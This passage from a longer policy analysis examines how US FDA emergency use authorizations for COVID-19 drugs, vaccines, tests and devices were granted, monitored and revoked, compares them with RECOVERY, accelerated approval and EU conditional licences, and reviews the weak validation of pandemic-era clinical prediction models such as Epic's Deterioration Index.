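*Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US* attributes the American review's later start, a few weeks after those in Britain and the EU, to the requirement, although the FDA then worked faster than either. It began reviewing Pfizer's vaccine on November 20 and authorized it on December 11. It authorized Moderna's a week later. Since the vaccines worked, an earlier start might have saved lives, but the wait gave the FDA two months of safety data from large randomized trials before millions of people received the vaccines.

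The FDA revoked the emergency authorizations of both vaccines in August 2025, but Pfizer's had been fully approved since August 23, 2021.

### Bamlanivimab

Bamlanivimab is a laboratory-made antibody from Eli Lilly. On November 9, 2020, the FDA used interim results from a randomized trial to authorize it for patients with mild or moderate COVID-19 who were at high risk of getting worse. The agency revoked the authorization 158 days later.

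Variants of the virus that resisted bamlanivimab were spreading across the country, and doctors had no test to identify a patient's variant before treatment. The FDA concluded that the benefits of giving the drug alone no longer outweighed the risks. A larger trial in the autumn of 2020 would not have prevented this, because most of the patients in it would have had the older virus. The FDA instead needed continuing information about which variants were circulating.

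Lilly already had a replacement. In February 2021 the FDA had authorized bamlanivimab together with a second antibody, etesevimab. Resistant variants eventually made the pair ineffective too, and later four other antibody products. The FDA learned to respond in smaller steps. For example, it barred sotrovimab only in regions where patients had probably caught a resistant variant. It stopped the use of Evusheld nationwide while more than 90% of circulating variants were resistant. Both products kept their authorizations, so use could have resumed if the virus had changed again.

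### Why the FDA revoked authorizations

For most drugs and vaccines whose emergency authorizations have ended, the FDA's archive gives the reason. These five show how much the reasons vary.

| Product | Authorized | Revoked | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine | March 2020 | June 2020 | Unlikely to work; serious heart problems |
| Bamlanivimab alone | November 2020 | April 2021 | Resistant variants had spread |
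| Remdesivir, an antiviral | May 2020 | April 2022 | Ordinary approval had replaced it |
| Janssen vaccine | February 2021 | June 2023 | Company's request; stock expired and no demand |
| Regiocit, a fluid for blood-filtering machines | August 2020 | January 2025 | Approved fluids were no longer scarce |

Only the hydroxychloroquine authorization was a mistake the FDA should arguably have recognized at the time. The FDA revoked it both because the evidence had been too weak from the beginning, as the faulty argument about dosing shows, and because RECOVERY supplied new data. If RECOVERY had found a benefit, people would now describe authorizing the drug on the same weak evidence as a reasonable risk.

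Bamlanivimab and Regiocit lost their authorizations because circumstances changed. Neither revocation shows that the FDA had asked for too little evidence.

The holder's request is the least informative reason for a revocation, because companies often ask the FDA to end an authorization once they stop selling the product. Citeline's *FDA Revokes EUA For Curative Test, Slew Of Other COVID-19 Products* reports that the agency revoked 16 authorizations in one batch, including those for masks and decontamination systems, at the manufacturers' request. But a request can also follow a failure. Lilly asked the FDA to end the authorization for its pair of antibodies when all its stock had expired and variants had made the treatment useless. Hydroxychloroquine also technically belongs in this group, since BARDA requested the revocation the same day the FDA granted it.

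### What the evidence floor predicted

An evidence floor is the least evidence that must exist before anyone uses a product. There were too few drugs and vaccines to judge such a floor by whether products with stronger evidence lasted longer. Of the ten in the original count, seven rested largely on randomized trials and three did not. Two drugs were revoked, and only one of them, hydroxychloroquine, was among those three. Even if both had been, chance alone would produce that result one time in 15. The numbers had not grown much by July 2023, when *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* counted 23 authorized medicines, of which the FDA had revoked or discontinued five.

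In August 2020, the FDA authorized convalescent plasma, taken from the blood of people who had recovered from COVID-19. The main evidence was a study of more than 35,000 patients, led by the Mayo Clinic. Among those who received plasma within three days of diagnosis, 8.7% died within a week, compared with 11.9% of those treated later. But everyone in the study got plasma, so the researchers could not tell whether it helped or whether the early and late groups differed in some other way.

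Senior officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had advised the FDA to be cautious, partly to protect recruitment for proper trials. Parasidis and colleagues report that recruitment did prove difficult. Three months after the authorization, a placebo-controlled trial found no significant benefit from plasma. In March 2021 the NIH stopped another trial because plasma was not helping patients with mild or moderate illness. The RECOVERY researchers learned more about hydroxychloroquine from fewer than 5,000 patients than the Mayo Clinic learned about plasma from 35,000, because they had a proper comparison group. Plasma would easily have met a minimum standard that specified only the number of patients.

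A randomized trial can also leave important questions unanswered, as remdesivir's did. In a trial with more than 1,000 hospital patients, those who recovered did so in 11 days on the drug and 15 on a placebo. Fewer patients died on remdesivir, 8% against 11.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then stopped the trial because they thought it unethical to withhold the drug from the placebo group, so the trial didn't establish whether remdesivir reduces deaths, the question that mattered most to many doctors. In October 2020 a larger trial by the World Health Organization suggested that the drug had little or no effect on deaths or on the length of hospital stays. The FDA fully approved remdesivir that month, and a WHO panel recommended against it in November.

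The quality of the evidence was a reasonable guide to whether a product did what its developer claimed at the time. Hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma had no good trials and proved disappointing, and many unreviewed antibody tests performed poorly. The vaccines met a demanding standard and worked. Remdesivir's trial tested a narrower claim than the one many people cared about. The FDA could not have predicted when bamlanivimab would stop working, however much earlier evidence it had.

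The evidence was much less useful for predicting whether the FDA would revoke an authorization. The FDA did not revoke plasma's authorization until August 2025, so the count of 17 excludes it. The same problem affects the 32 of the 54 authorized medical devices for which Moshkovits and Shepshelovich found no evidence at all. The FDA revoked only seven of the 54 authorizations, so at least 25 of those 32 devices kept theirs, and we can infer very little from that about whether they worked.

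## Why were some failures found late?

Faults in authorized products often took months to discover. Moshkovits and Shepshelovich found a median of 230 days to revocation, with the middle half of cases falling between 107 and 429 days. It is unclear from their abstract whether the median covers all 17 revocations or only the ten for ineffectiveness or safety.

The time from authorization to revocation is a poor measure of detection time, which runs from the first use of a faulty product to its withdrawal. Hospitals may have started using a product weeks after its authorization, and the FDA may have taken weeks to act on the evidence. Bamlanivimab was authorized for 158 days, but it worked at first, so most of that time was not a delay in finding a fault.

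The median also leaves out every faulty product that was still authorized on October 1, 2021, when, according to CIDRAP, the researchers checked. They could follow a product authorized in late January 2021 for only 252 days. The faults that took longest to find are the most likely to be missing, so the typical faulty product may have stayed in use much longer than 230 days.

### What reports of harm reveal

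Doctors can usually choose whether to report a suspected side effect of an approved drug. For COVID-19 drugs under an EUA, the FDA required prescribers to report any serious adverse event or medication error that might be related to the drug within seven days.

Reports work well when a single case is enough to show the cause, as when a nurse gives ten times the right dose because two vials look alike. FDA staff reviewed medication errors as the reports came in so that they could recommend fixes.

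Reports are much less useful for common events. A heart attack in a 75-year-old with severe COVID-19 could be due to the drug, the virus or neither, and a doctor who doesn't suspect the drug won't report the heart attack, even if reporting is compulsory. Reports are also hard to interpret without knowing how many patients took the drug, which nobody knew for hydroxychloroquine. Forty reported heart attacks would be alarming among 4,000 patients but perhaps unremarkable among 400,000.

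Makers of COVID-19 tests had to report suspected false results. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, information also came from complaints by doctors and patients, and from FDA staff who searched websites and advertisements for illegal tests. Such searches can find a misleading advertisement fairly easily, but a false negative is much harder to find because the patient usually goes home and recovers without anyone learning that the test was wrong.

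### How monitoring found two rare side effects of vaccines

Monitoring worked much better for the COVID-19 vaccines. The FDA required enhanced surveillance when it authorized them. *The Food and Drug Administration's Emergency Use Authorization* (National Academies, 2021) summarizes a workshop where Peter Marks, the agency's vaccine chief, explained this requirement. Health workers had to report serious events after vaccination, and anyone else could also report them. Officials counted the doses too, so they could calculate reporting rates.

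On April 13, 2021, 45 days after the FDA authorized the Janssen vaccine, the FDA and CDC recommended a pause in its use. They had six reports of clots in the veins that drain the brain, combined with low platelets, after about 6.8 million doses. This combination is so rare that even a few cases were suspicious, whereas six heart attacks among that many people would not have been. European regulators had also linked AstraZeneca's similar vaccine to the same disorder the week before.

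The agencies used the pause to look for more cases and to warn doctors that heparin, a common treatment for clots, might make this disorder worse. Ten days later, when there were 15 confirmed cases, they let vaccination resume with a warning about the risk. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

Heart inflammation after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took longer to find because it also occurs in unvaccinated young people, and because few teenagers and young men got a vaccine before the spring of 2021. By June, the CDC had calculated about 41 reported cases per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, compared with about two per million among older men. The FDA added a warning on June 25, 196 days after it authorized Pfizer's vaccine. Officials still recommended vaccination for young men because they judged that the benefits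 outweighed the risk. The CDC later advised that a longer gap between doses might reduce that risk.

Besides collecting reports, the CDC used the Vaccine Safety Datalink, in which analysts search the records of several large health organizations every week for conditions chosen in advance. They compared people who had recently received a COVID-19 vaccine with similar people vaccinated some weeks earlier. Everyone in the comparison had chosen vaccination, which removed one important difference between the groups. These searches also found more heart inflammation than expected in young people shortly after vaccination.

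Searches of health records can mislead when the groups being compared differ in ways analysts cannot adjust for. Buccheri, James and colleagues describe a Swedish example in *Large simple randomized controlled trials* (2025). Data from a national heart registry suggested that patients with a new type of stent, a tube that holds an artery open, were more likely to die within a year than patients with the older type. Swedish doctors cut their use of the new stents from about 60% in 2005 to 15% in 2007. Long-term results from randomized trials did not confirm the danger.

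### Why the accuracy of many tests stayed unknown

Researchers need people known to be infected to measure how many infections a test catches, and people known to be uninfected to measure how often it gives false alarms. Because samples from infected patients were scarce at first, the FDA authorized 59 tests using results from contrived samples, which the HHS Office of Inspector General considers less reliable. Most other developers compared their tests with an earlier test, which might share the same errors. According to CIDRAP, Moshkovits and Shepshelovich concluded that the tests' true accuracy and their rate of false results in real use had only been estimated.

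The share of positive results that are wrong also depends on who takes the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of infections and gives a false alarm in 2% of healthy people. If 1% of 10,000 people are infected, the test will find 90 of them and wrongly flag 198 others, so most of the positive results will be wrong. If 20% are infected, only about 8% of the positives will be wrong. Even a developer with excellent laboratory data could not have given a single figure for this share that was right in both situations.

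Independent laboratory checks can solve part of this problem. The FDA sent the same validation material to all developers of molecular tests, which detect the virus's genes, so that users could compare the results. The National Cancer Institute ran similar checks on antibody tests. Such checks can show that one molecular test needs ten times as much virus as another to give a positive result, but not how well either test performs when patients swab themselves at home.

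Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, told the National Academies' workshop that tests should not enter the market "sight unseen". He wanted a permanent central program to validate them. He said South Korea had authorized tests faster because it had earlier access to patients' specimens and evaluated tests centrally. If he is right, an early independent check need not cause delay, as long as the laboratory and the samples are ready.

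### Plasma for 94,000 patients, with no comparison

Laboratory checks could not show whether convalescent plasma saved lives. The United States and Britain both gave it to thousands of patients, but only Britain did so in a way that let researchers find out.

In March 2020, American doctors who wanted to treat COVID-19 patients with convalescent plasma had to apply to the FDA separately for each patient. One New York institution made 45 applications in two weeks. The Mayo Clinic then set up an expanded access program, which gives patients an unapproved treatment outside a trial. The clinic planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717, as Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues (2021) report in *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States*.

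| | US expanded access program | RECOVERY's plasma comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 3 to August 23, 2020 | May 28, 2020 to January 15, 2021 |
| Patients | 94,287 received plasma | 5,795 assigned to plasma, 5,763 to usual care |
| Comparison group | None | Chosen at random |
| Deaths | 25.2% within 30 days | 24% within 28 days in both groups |

The program did provide good evidence on one kind of harm, serious transfusion reactions. Fewer than 1% of patients had one, and since these reactions happen within hours, doctors could judge fairly well whether the plasma was responsible.

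Its death rates were much harder to interpret. They fell from 36% among patients who enrolled in April to 22% among those who enrolled in August, but hospitals were also treating less severely ill patients and using other drugs. Among patients whose other medicines were on record, 29% of those on steroids died, compared with 23% of the rest. Randomized evidence showed that a steroid saved lives in patients who needed oxygen, so the most likely explanation for the higher death rate is that doctors had given steroids to the sicker patients.

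*Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for a later trial, explains that researchers tried to make up for the missing control group by comparing 3,082 patients according to the antibody level of the plasma they received. Patients who got more antibodies died less often. But nobody had assigned the antibody levels at random, and the result would be the same if low-antibody plasma were harmful and high-antibody plasma had no effect.

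Abani, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, found the same death rate in patients who received plasma and those who did not. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% reduction in deaths to a 7% increase. The plasma had high antibody levels, well above the FDA's threshold for "high titre". Ten earlier trials, with only 1,495 patients in total, had suggested a 23% reduction, but they were too small to rule out chance.

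*The efficiency of convalescent plasma in COVID-19 patients*, a later analysis of trials with about 21,000 patients, also found no significant benefit overall, but it found fewer deaths in the trials where neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting plasma. The patients in those trials were at much lower risk than RECOVERY's, so plasma may have helped some people slightly. It clearly did not do what many doctors had hoped for in ordinary hospital patients.

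### How RECOVERY got answers quickly

RECOVERY began recruiting on March 19, 2020, nine days after its organizers submitted the protocol. By June 8 it had enrolled 11,303 patients at 175 hospitals.

The organizers achieved this by asking very little of hospital staff. Buccheri and colleagues describe a three-page leaflet for patients, 20 minutes of training for staff and a one-page form at the start and end of follow-up. National health records supplied most of the other data, including deaths of patients who had moved to another hospital. The trial tested several treatments, so the organizers could drop a drug that failed and add another without starting a new trial.

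Within three months, the trial had shown that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, did. The University of Oxford's *Dexamethasone reduces death in hospitalised patients with severe respiratory complications of COVID-19* reports results for 2,104 patients given dexamethasone and 4,321 given usual care. Deaths fell by about a third among patients on ventilators and by about a fifth among those on oxygen alone. Patients who needed neither did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. Doctors could hardly have learned which patients to leave untreated from a registry of treated patients.

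*RECOVERY EU Protocol Synopsis* (2025) reports that the RECOVERY trial had produced clear results for fifteen COVID-19 treatments, five of which saved lives. Doctors had found most of these drugs promising enough to try, so their judgment alone was not a good guide to what worked.

RECOVERY could still have been faster. It recruited only about 15% of eligible patients, with individual hospitals ranging from 3% to 80%. Knowlson, Torgerson and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*, estimate that with 50% recruitment, the dexamethasone result could have come on April 9 instead of June 16 and saved about 2,900 more lives by mid-July. April 9 is too early, because the trial measured deaths over 28 days and, on these assumptions, recruitment would have ended on April 1 and follow-up on April 29. The estimate of lives saved is therefore probably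 too high, but a result in early May would still have helped many patients. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, calculate that two extra research nurses per hospital would have been worth the money, though they also use the April 9 date.

Britain had advantages in running a trial like RECOVERY, including a national health service and a single patient number that linked its records. The main purpose of the Mayo Clinic's program in the United States was to give patients access to plasma, and those assigned to usual care might have tried to get it elsewhere. But the program reached 2,211 hospitals and care facilities and enrolled about nine times as many patients as RECOVERY's plasma comparison. If its organizers had randomized even one patient in nine, the FDA might have had a reliable answer about whether plasma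 worked around the time it authorized the treatment.

### What monitoring needs

Anyone who permits early use of a drug or a hospital's prediction model needs to count the uses from the first day. With a count, even an absence of harm is informative. If 3,000 patients have used a product and complete follow-up finds no case of a particular injury, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. The absence of cases means much less if there may have been only 300 patients, or if nobody followed them up.

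Monitoring also needs a comparison. The normal rate of a condition may be enough when the injury is as rare and distinctive as the Janssen clots. It would not have shown whether plasma changed a death rate of about one in four, so that question needed a randomized trial.

Someone must also be required to review all the data. A prescriber with a duty to report sees only a few patients and is busy treating them. In the RECOVERY trial, an independent committee regularly reviewed the results, which the investigators did not see. On January 14, 2021, the committee advised the investigators to stop recruiting patients to test plasma, and the investigators stopped the next day.

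The FDA narrowed its authorization of plasma but did not revoke it until August 2025. No result would automatically have forced a decision. Officials can set a threshold that does so before the data arrive, such as a certain number of cases above the normal rate or a trial that rules out a worthwhile benefit. If it were crossed, they would have to decide whether to continue and explain why. This need not mean permanent withdrawal, since the Janssen vaccine was back in use after ten days.

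## Why did temporary permissions last so long?

The US COVID-19 public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023. At the start of December 2026, six COVID-19 drugs and many tests and other devices still had emergency authorizations. This was legal because section 564 does not set an end date for each authorization.

An authorization ends only when someone acts. The health secretary can terminate the declaration behind it, or the FDA can revoke it. A product that wins ordinary approval no longer needs emergency permission, but the FDA may still leave the authorization in place.

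### Two separate emergencies

The public health emergency that ended in May 2023 was declared under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, but a different law governs EUAs. According to a legal summary in JD Supra (2023), a declaration under section 564 of that law stays in effect until the health secretary terminates it, even if the public health emergency has ended.

On March 15, 2023, eight weeks before the public health emergency ended, HHS amended the determination that supported the COVID-19 declarations. The 2020 version had found that an emergency existed, and the amendment added a significant potential for one, a looser ground that Congress had introduced in 2013. The authorizations could then continue even if nobody thought the emergency was still going on.

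The FDA also kept issuing new emergency use authorizations (EUAs). In March 2026 the FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostics EUAs* page listed 74 antigen tests, which detect the virus's proteins. Nineteen were first authorized after the public health emergency ended, and most of those test for flu as well as COVID-19. They may well be useful, but it is hard to argue that the country had an urgent shortage of COVID-19 tests in 2024. By then the EUA seems to have become an easier alternative to ordinary clearance.

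Older authorizations have lasted even longer. The FDA still lists tests it first authorized in 2013 for H7N9 bird flu and for MERS, another coronavirus disease. It also says it will terminate a 2011 authorization for handing out the antibiotic doxycycline after an anthrax attack, although the arrangements that replaced it date from 2016. A declaration on enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, lasted eight years, and the FDA's archive lists only one test that depended on it.

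The swine flu authorizations were issued before Congress dropped the one-year limit on declarations, and they ended in June 2010, about 14 months after the first one. Swine flu turned out to be much milder than COVID-19, so the old limit does not explain the whole difference. But it did require someone to decide each year that the country still needed emergency permissions.

### The 2023 plan for medical devices

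The FDA began planning for the end of the COVID-19 device authorizations in 2021, and in March 2023 it published two guidance documents. One covered devices with an EUA, and the other covered devices that had not needed one because the FDA had chosen not to enforce some of its usual requirements during the pandemic.

In a webinar, the FDA told manufacturers of devices with an emergency use authorization (EUA) that the health department intended to give 180 days' notice before ending a declaration. The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices Issued Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs)* (2023) advised them how to prepare. A manufacturer that wanted to keep selling its device had to apply for ordinary marketing authorization before the declaration ended. According to MedTech Dive, the application should include a "Transition Implementation Plan" for devices the company had already distributed.

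The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explain that the agency does not intend to object to continued sales while it considers an application, as long as it has accepted the application for review by the date the declaration ends. This policy gives companies a good reason to apply, but only once they know that date. The guidance did not set one, and the health secretary did not give notice until June 29, 2026, more than three years after the FDA published the guidance.

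Most of the policies that relaxed enforcement for the other group of devices were originally set to end with the public health emergency. The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) extended them by 180 days and divided the return to normal rules into three phases. In the first, which began when the emergency ended, manufacturers were to resume the usual reporting of injuries and malfunctions. In the second, which began 90 days later, they were to register their businesses and list their devices with the FDA. By the start of the third, 180 days after the emergency ended, they needed to have applied for marketing authorization for any device that required it if they wanted to continue distributing it.

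| Permission | How it ends | End date | Time after the public health emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed enforcement for many devices | Fixed period after the emergency | November 2023 | 6 months |
| EUAs for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines | FDA revoked them | August 2025 | 2 years 3 months |
| EUAs for tests, masks and other devices | Secretary terminated the declarations | December 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
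| EUAs for drugs | Secretary terminated the declaration | June 2027 | 4 years 1 month |

The comparison is imperfect because some devices under relaxed enforcement were modified versions of products the FDA had already cleared, and their makers could return to the old version fairly easily. Still, the FDA was dealing with the same pandemic in both cases, and the permissions with a fixed end finished about three years before the device EUAs.

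### What remained in late 2026

The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* page lists six COVID-19 drugs. Two of them, Paxlovid and baricitinib, have full approval for adults and keep their emergency authorizations only for younger patients. Lagevrio, an antiviral pill, has never had full approval. By June 2027, doctors will have been prescribing it under emergency authorization for five and a half years.

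Far more tests remained. Besides the 74 antigen tests, the FDA still listed more than 100 molecular tests in March 2026, including the CDC test whose contaminated kits caused so much trouble in February 2020. The FDA may have revoked some of these authorizations since then. Any that are left will end on December 26, 2026, along with those for masks and other devices.

When the FDA revoked the three vaccine authorizations in August 2025, all three vaccines had ordinary licences, but these covered fewer people than the authorizations had. Only people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk were eligible. Pfizer's licence also started at age five, so its vaccine no longer had FDA permission for younger children. An agency that ends a temporary permission may therefore also be deciding who can get the product, even if it records the change as a return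 to normal.

### Why officials put off ending them

Some of the delay was reasonable. The virus was still circulating, and some patients had few alternatives. In March 2024 the FDA authorized Pemgarda, an antibody to prevent COVID-19 in people whose immune systems are too weak to respond well to a vaccine. Ending the drug declaration earlier would have hurt those patients.

Hospitals and patients also come to rely on a product. When the FDA drafted its plan for devices, it asked whether 180 days' notice would be long enough to avoid making shortages worse, as MedTech Dive reported. The law lets a patient who has already received an unapproved product continue with it after the authorization ends if the patient's doctor finds this necessary, according to the FDA's *FAQs* on the end of an emergency.

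The government did not act until ending the permissions would disrupt very little. According to a June 2026 report in RT, a magazine for respiratory therapists, the health department explained that approved products were widely available, reliance on the emergency ones had declined, and manufacturers had had several years to prepare. All of this had probably been true of many tests for some time.

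By the end of 2025 the FDA had granted ordinary marketing authorization to 70 COVID-19 tests, so an approved alternative probably existed for many of the tests on the emergency list. ACON's Flowflex home test received ordinary authorization in November 2023, yet a test of the same name was still on the emergency list in March 2026. The FDA can move faster, as it did in 2019 and 2020 when it cleared four Zika antibody tests through the ordinary process and revoked each one's emergency authorization the same day.

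Companies sometimes finish the work without a deadline. Citeline's *New FDA List Shows 18 COVID-19 Tests With Traditional Authorization* reported an earlier count, when more than 400 diagnostics were still on sale under EUAs. Nearly half of the 70 ordinary authorizations listed by the end of 2025 were dated that year, before the secretary had announced any end date. A company that expects to sell a test for years has good reason to want a permission that no secretary can end with 180 days' notice, and the studies for a test are fairly cheap.

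The incentives are worse for a drug that needs a large clinical trial. The company is already selling the drug, so a good result may add little to its income, while a bad one could end its sales. The trial may also cost tens of millions of dollars. There are too few examples from COVID-19 to show how often companies delay such trials, but for more than 30 years the FDA has been approving other drugs on companies' promises to provide evidence later.

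### Accelerated approval and Makena

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. It lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, the agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to find out.

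In 2022 the HHS Office of Inspector General examined the 278 applications that had received accelerated approval since 1992 and found that 104 had at least one incomplete confirmatory trial. Many of those drugs were recent, so their trials were not necessarily late, but 35 had a trial past its original completion date. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials.

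These figures are bad but not hopeless, since about two-thirds of the drugs with incomplete trials were still on schedule. A completed trial can also leave the harder problem of what to do with a drug that turns out not to work.

The best-known example is Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. About 37% of those who got the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who got a placebo. The FDA treated fewer early births as a surrogate for healthier babies and required a second trial to check whether the babies benefited.

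The second trial, PROLONG, had begun in 2009, and its results came out in 2019. It included 1,708 women and found that Makena made almost no difference. In the Makena group, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% in the placebo group, and the babies were no healthier.

The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020. The drug's owner, Covis Pharma, asked for a hearing, which the FDA held two years later. The FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the agency withdrew approval in April 2023. By then, Makena had been on the market for 12 years, the last four of them after the trial meant to confirm its benefit failed to do so.

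Covis argued that Makena might still help American women at high risk, because the women in PROLONG were at lower risk than those in the first trial and about three-quarters of them lived outside the United States. The trial had recruited abroad partly because American doctors were already using the drug and few of their patients wanted to risk getting a placebo. Early approval had made the confirmatory trial harder to run in the United States, and the company could then cite the foreign participants as a reason to doubt the result. The FDA was right to reject this argument, because nobody had shown that the drug worked in the high-risk group either. But officials had to spend years making that case while doctors kept prescribing Makena.

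Congress gave the FDA stronger powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. By the date of approval, the agency must set conditions for the trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report on progress every 180 days. Congress also replaced the slow hearing process with a quicker one, in which a company can meet the commissioner and appeal in writing.

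Starting the trial early is probably the most useful of these changes, because patients are easier to recruit when they cannot get the drug outside the trial. But the approval still does not expire if the trial is late. The FDA has to notice the delay, decide it is serious enough, and begin the withdrawal itself.

### Permission that stops unless someone renews it

Before the European Union renews a one-year conditional marketing authorisation, the European Medicines Agency reviews the new data and checks whether the company has met its obligations. The arrangement worked well for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The companies supplied the missing evidence, and the European Commission converted both permissions to standard licences in October 2022. The FDA had fully approved Pfizer's vaccine more than a year earlier, but kept the emergency authorization in place for other uses.

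Annual renewal can still become routine. In 2014 the EU conditionally authorised Translarna, a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A trial published later did not clearly confirm that the drug worked, and the EU renewed the permission on condition that the company run another. After that trial's results were also disappointing, the European Medicines Agency recommended in September 2023 against a further renewal. The company contested the recommendation, families wanted to keep the drug, and the European Commission did not make a final decision until March 2025. A conditional authorisation remains valid while a renewal application is under review, so Translarna stayed on sale throughout.

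The rule nevertheless changes who has to make the case. With an EUA or an accelerated approval, an official who doubts a product has to make the case against it to everyone who wants to keep using it. With a permission that expires, the company has to show why the permission should continue, and the regulator has to review the evidence on a known date. This matters most when the evidence is unclear, because people tend to accept the default under either rule.

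Expiry can also do harm. Suppose a health agency gives hospitals permission for 90 days to use its model for predicting intensive care. If the review is late, hospitals could lose a working model in the middle of a winter surge. The FDA's policy for devices sensibly avoids this problem by letting a product stay in use while the FDA considers an application that arrived on time. The Translarna case shows that the extension needs its own end date. The health agency might allow one extra month for a late review, and after that let hospitals continue only if an official has looked at the results and publicly decided to renew the permission.

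## Does the medical record carry over to AI?

People also rushed AI into use during the pandemic. Many of the models predicted which patients would become seriously ill, as the health agency's hypothetical model does. They are probably the closest available evidence on using AI in an emergency with less testing than usual.

### Prediction models for COVID-19

By April 7, 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, researchers had described at least 66 models for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting who would catch it or fall seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, checked each for risk of bias, meaning faults in a study that could make a model look better than it is. They found a high or unclear risk in all 66 and recommended none for use.

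The published scores had looked excellent. Researchers usually reported a C index, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who gets worse than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The models that predicted the course of the disease scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The final update of Wynants and colleagues' review covers 381 new models for predicting risk or the course of the disease, and 225 tests of existing models on new patients. Of these 606 entries, 545 had a high risk of bias, and only seven of the new models had a low risk.

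The most common fault was having too few patients. Half of the models used data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only about 74 of these had the outcome the model was supposed to predict. With so few cases, a model can easily learn patterns that do not hold elsewhere, such as one hospital's habits. Researchers also mishandled missing data in 48% of the entries. Some left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, which distorts the results because those patients had neither recovered nor died.

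Lack of time explains only some of this. In 151 of the 606 entries, the data and the design were adequate and only the statistical analysis was at fault, so a better analysis would have avoided the problem without more patients.

Sound tests on new patients gave much lower scores, between 0.56 and 0.78. All of these tests came from one study of 411 patients at a single British centre, so they are fairly limited evidence. Wynants and colleagues eventually identified eight models that performed adequately. One of them, the PRIEST score for emergency departments, was built on an existing early-warning score. The reviewers note that updating an old model usually takes less data than developing a new one and gives more robust predictions, which is useful when time is short.

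The reviewers did not count how many hospitals used the bad models. About two in five of the new models were available in a convenient form such as a web calculator, so any doctor could have tried them. Hospitals also used some unpublished models, which the review could not cover.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did no better. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from the first nine months of 2020. They excluded more than 250 from detailed review, mostly for leaving out basic information such as how the researchers chose the final model. The University of Cambridge's news summary of the published version, *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, reports that 62 studies remained and that none of their models was fit for clinical use.

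Several research teams used scans of children as their examples without COVID-19 and scans of adults as their examples with it, so a model could score well by telling children from adults. Of the 61 studies counted in the preprint, 47 tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported a test on outside data, but in one of them the "outside" images included those used for training.

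Even a proper outside test may miss this kind of fault. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* showed that X-ray models got most of their performance from shortcuts, which are features that correlated with COVID-19 in the data but were not signs of the disease. Another hospital's images can contain the same shortcuts, and then the model will pass there too.

### The Epic Deterioration Index

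Hospitals used one prediction model on a large scale before anyone had tested it independently. The Deterioration Index, made by the health records software company Epic, recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. More than 100 American hospitals had it, and doctors widely used it to support decisions about COVID-19 patients.

In *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan tested the index on 392 COVID-19 admissions. In 103 of these, the patient died or needed intensive care or a ventilator. The index scored 0.79 on the same scale as the C index. At a high alert threshold, it flagged 14% of the patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically about a day after the first alert. But it missed 61% of the patients who deteriorated.

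So the index was useful for deciding who needed extra attention, but using it to decide who did not was dangerous, because about one in ten patients whose scores stayed low still got worse. The Michigan researchers learned this from only ten weeks of admissions at one medical centre. Other hospitals could have run a similar check on their ordinary pneumonia patients before the pandemic.

Epic's own figure for the index was about right. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined seven studies with 542,983 hospital stays and also got 0.79, compared with Epic's 0.80. Epic's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. In one study of nine hospitals, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A hospital reading Epic's documentation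 in March 2020 could not have known which figures to trust.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the index's performance. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found acceptable performance for single readings but poor performance for whole hospital stays. Performance was worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The Michigan study had found no difference by race or sex, but it included far fewer patients.

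### Monitoring AI medical devices

By August 2024 the FDA had authorized about 950 medical devices that use AI. Nearly all came through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is similar to one already on the market. The company does not have to test the new device prospectively on patients.

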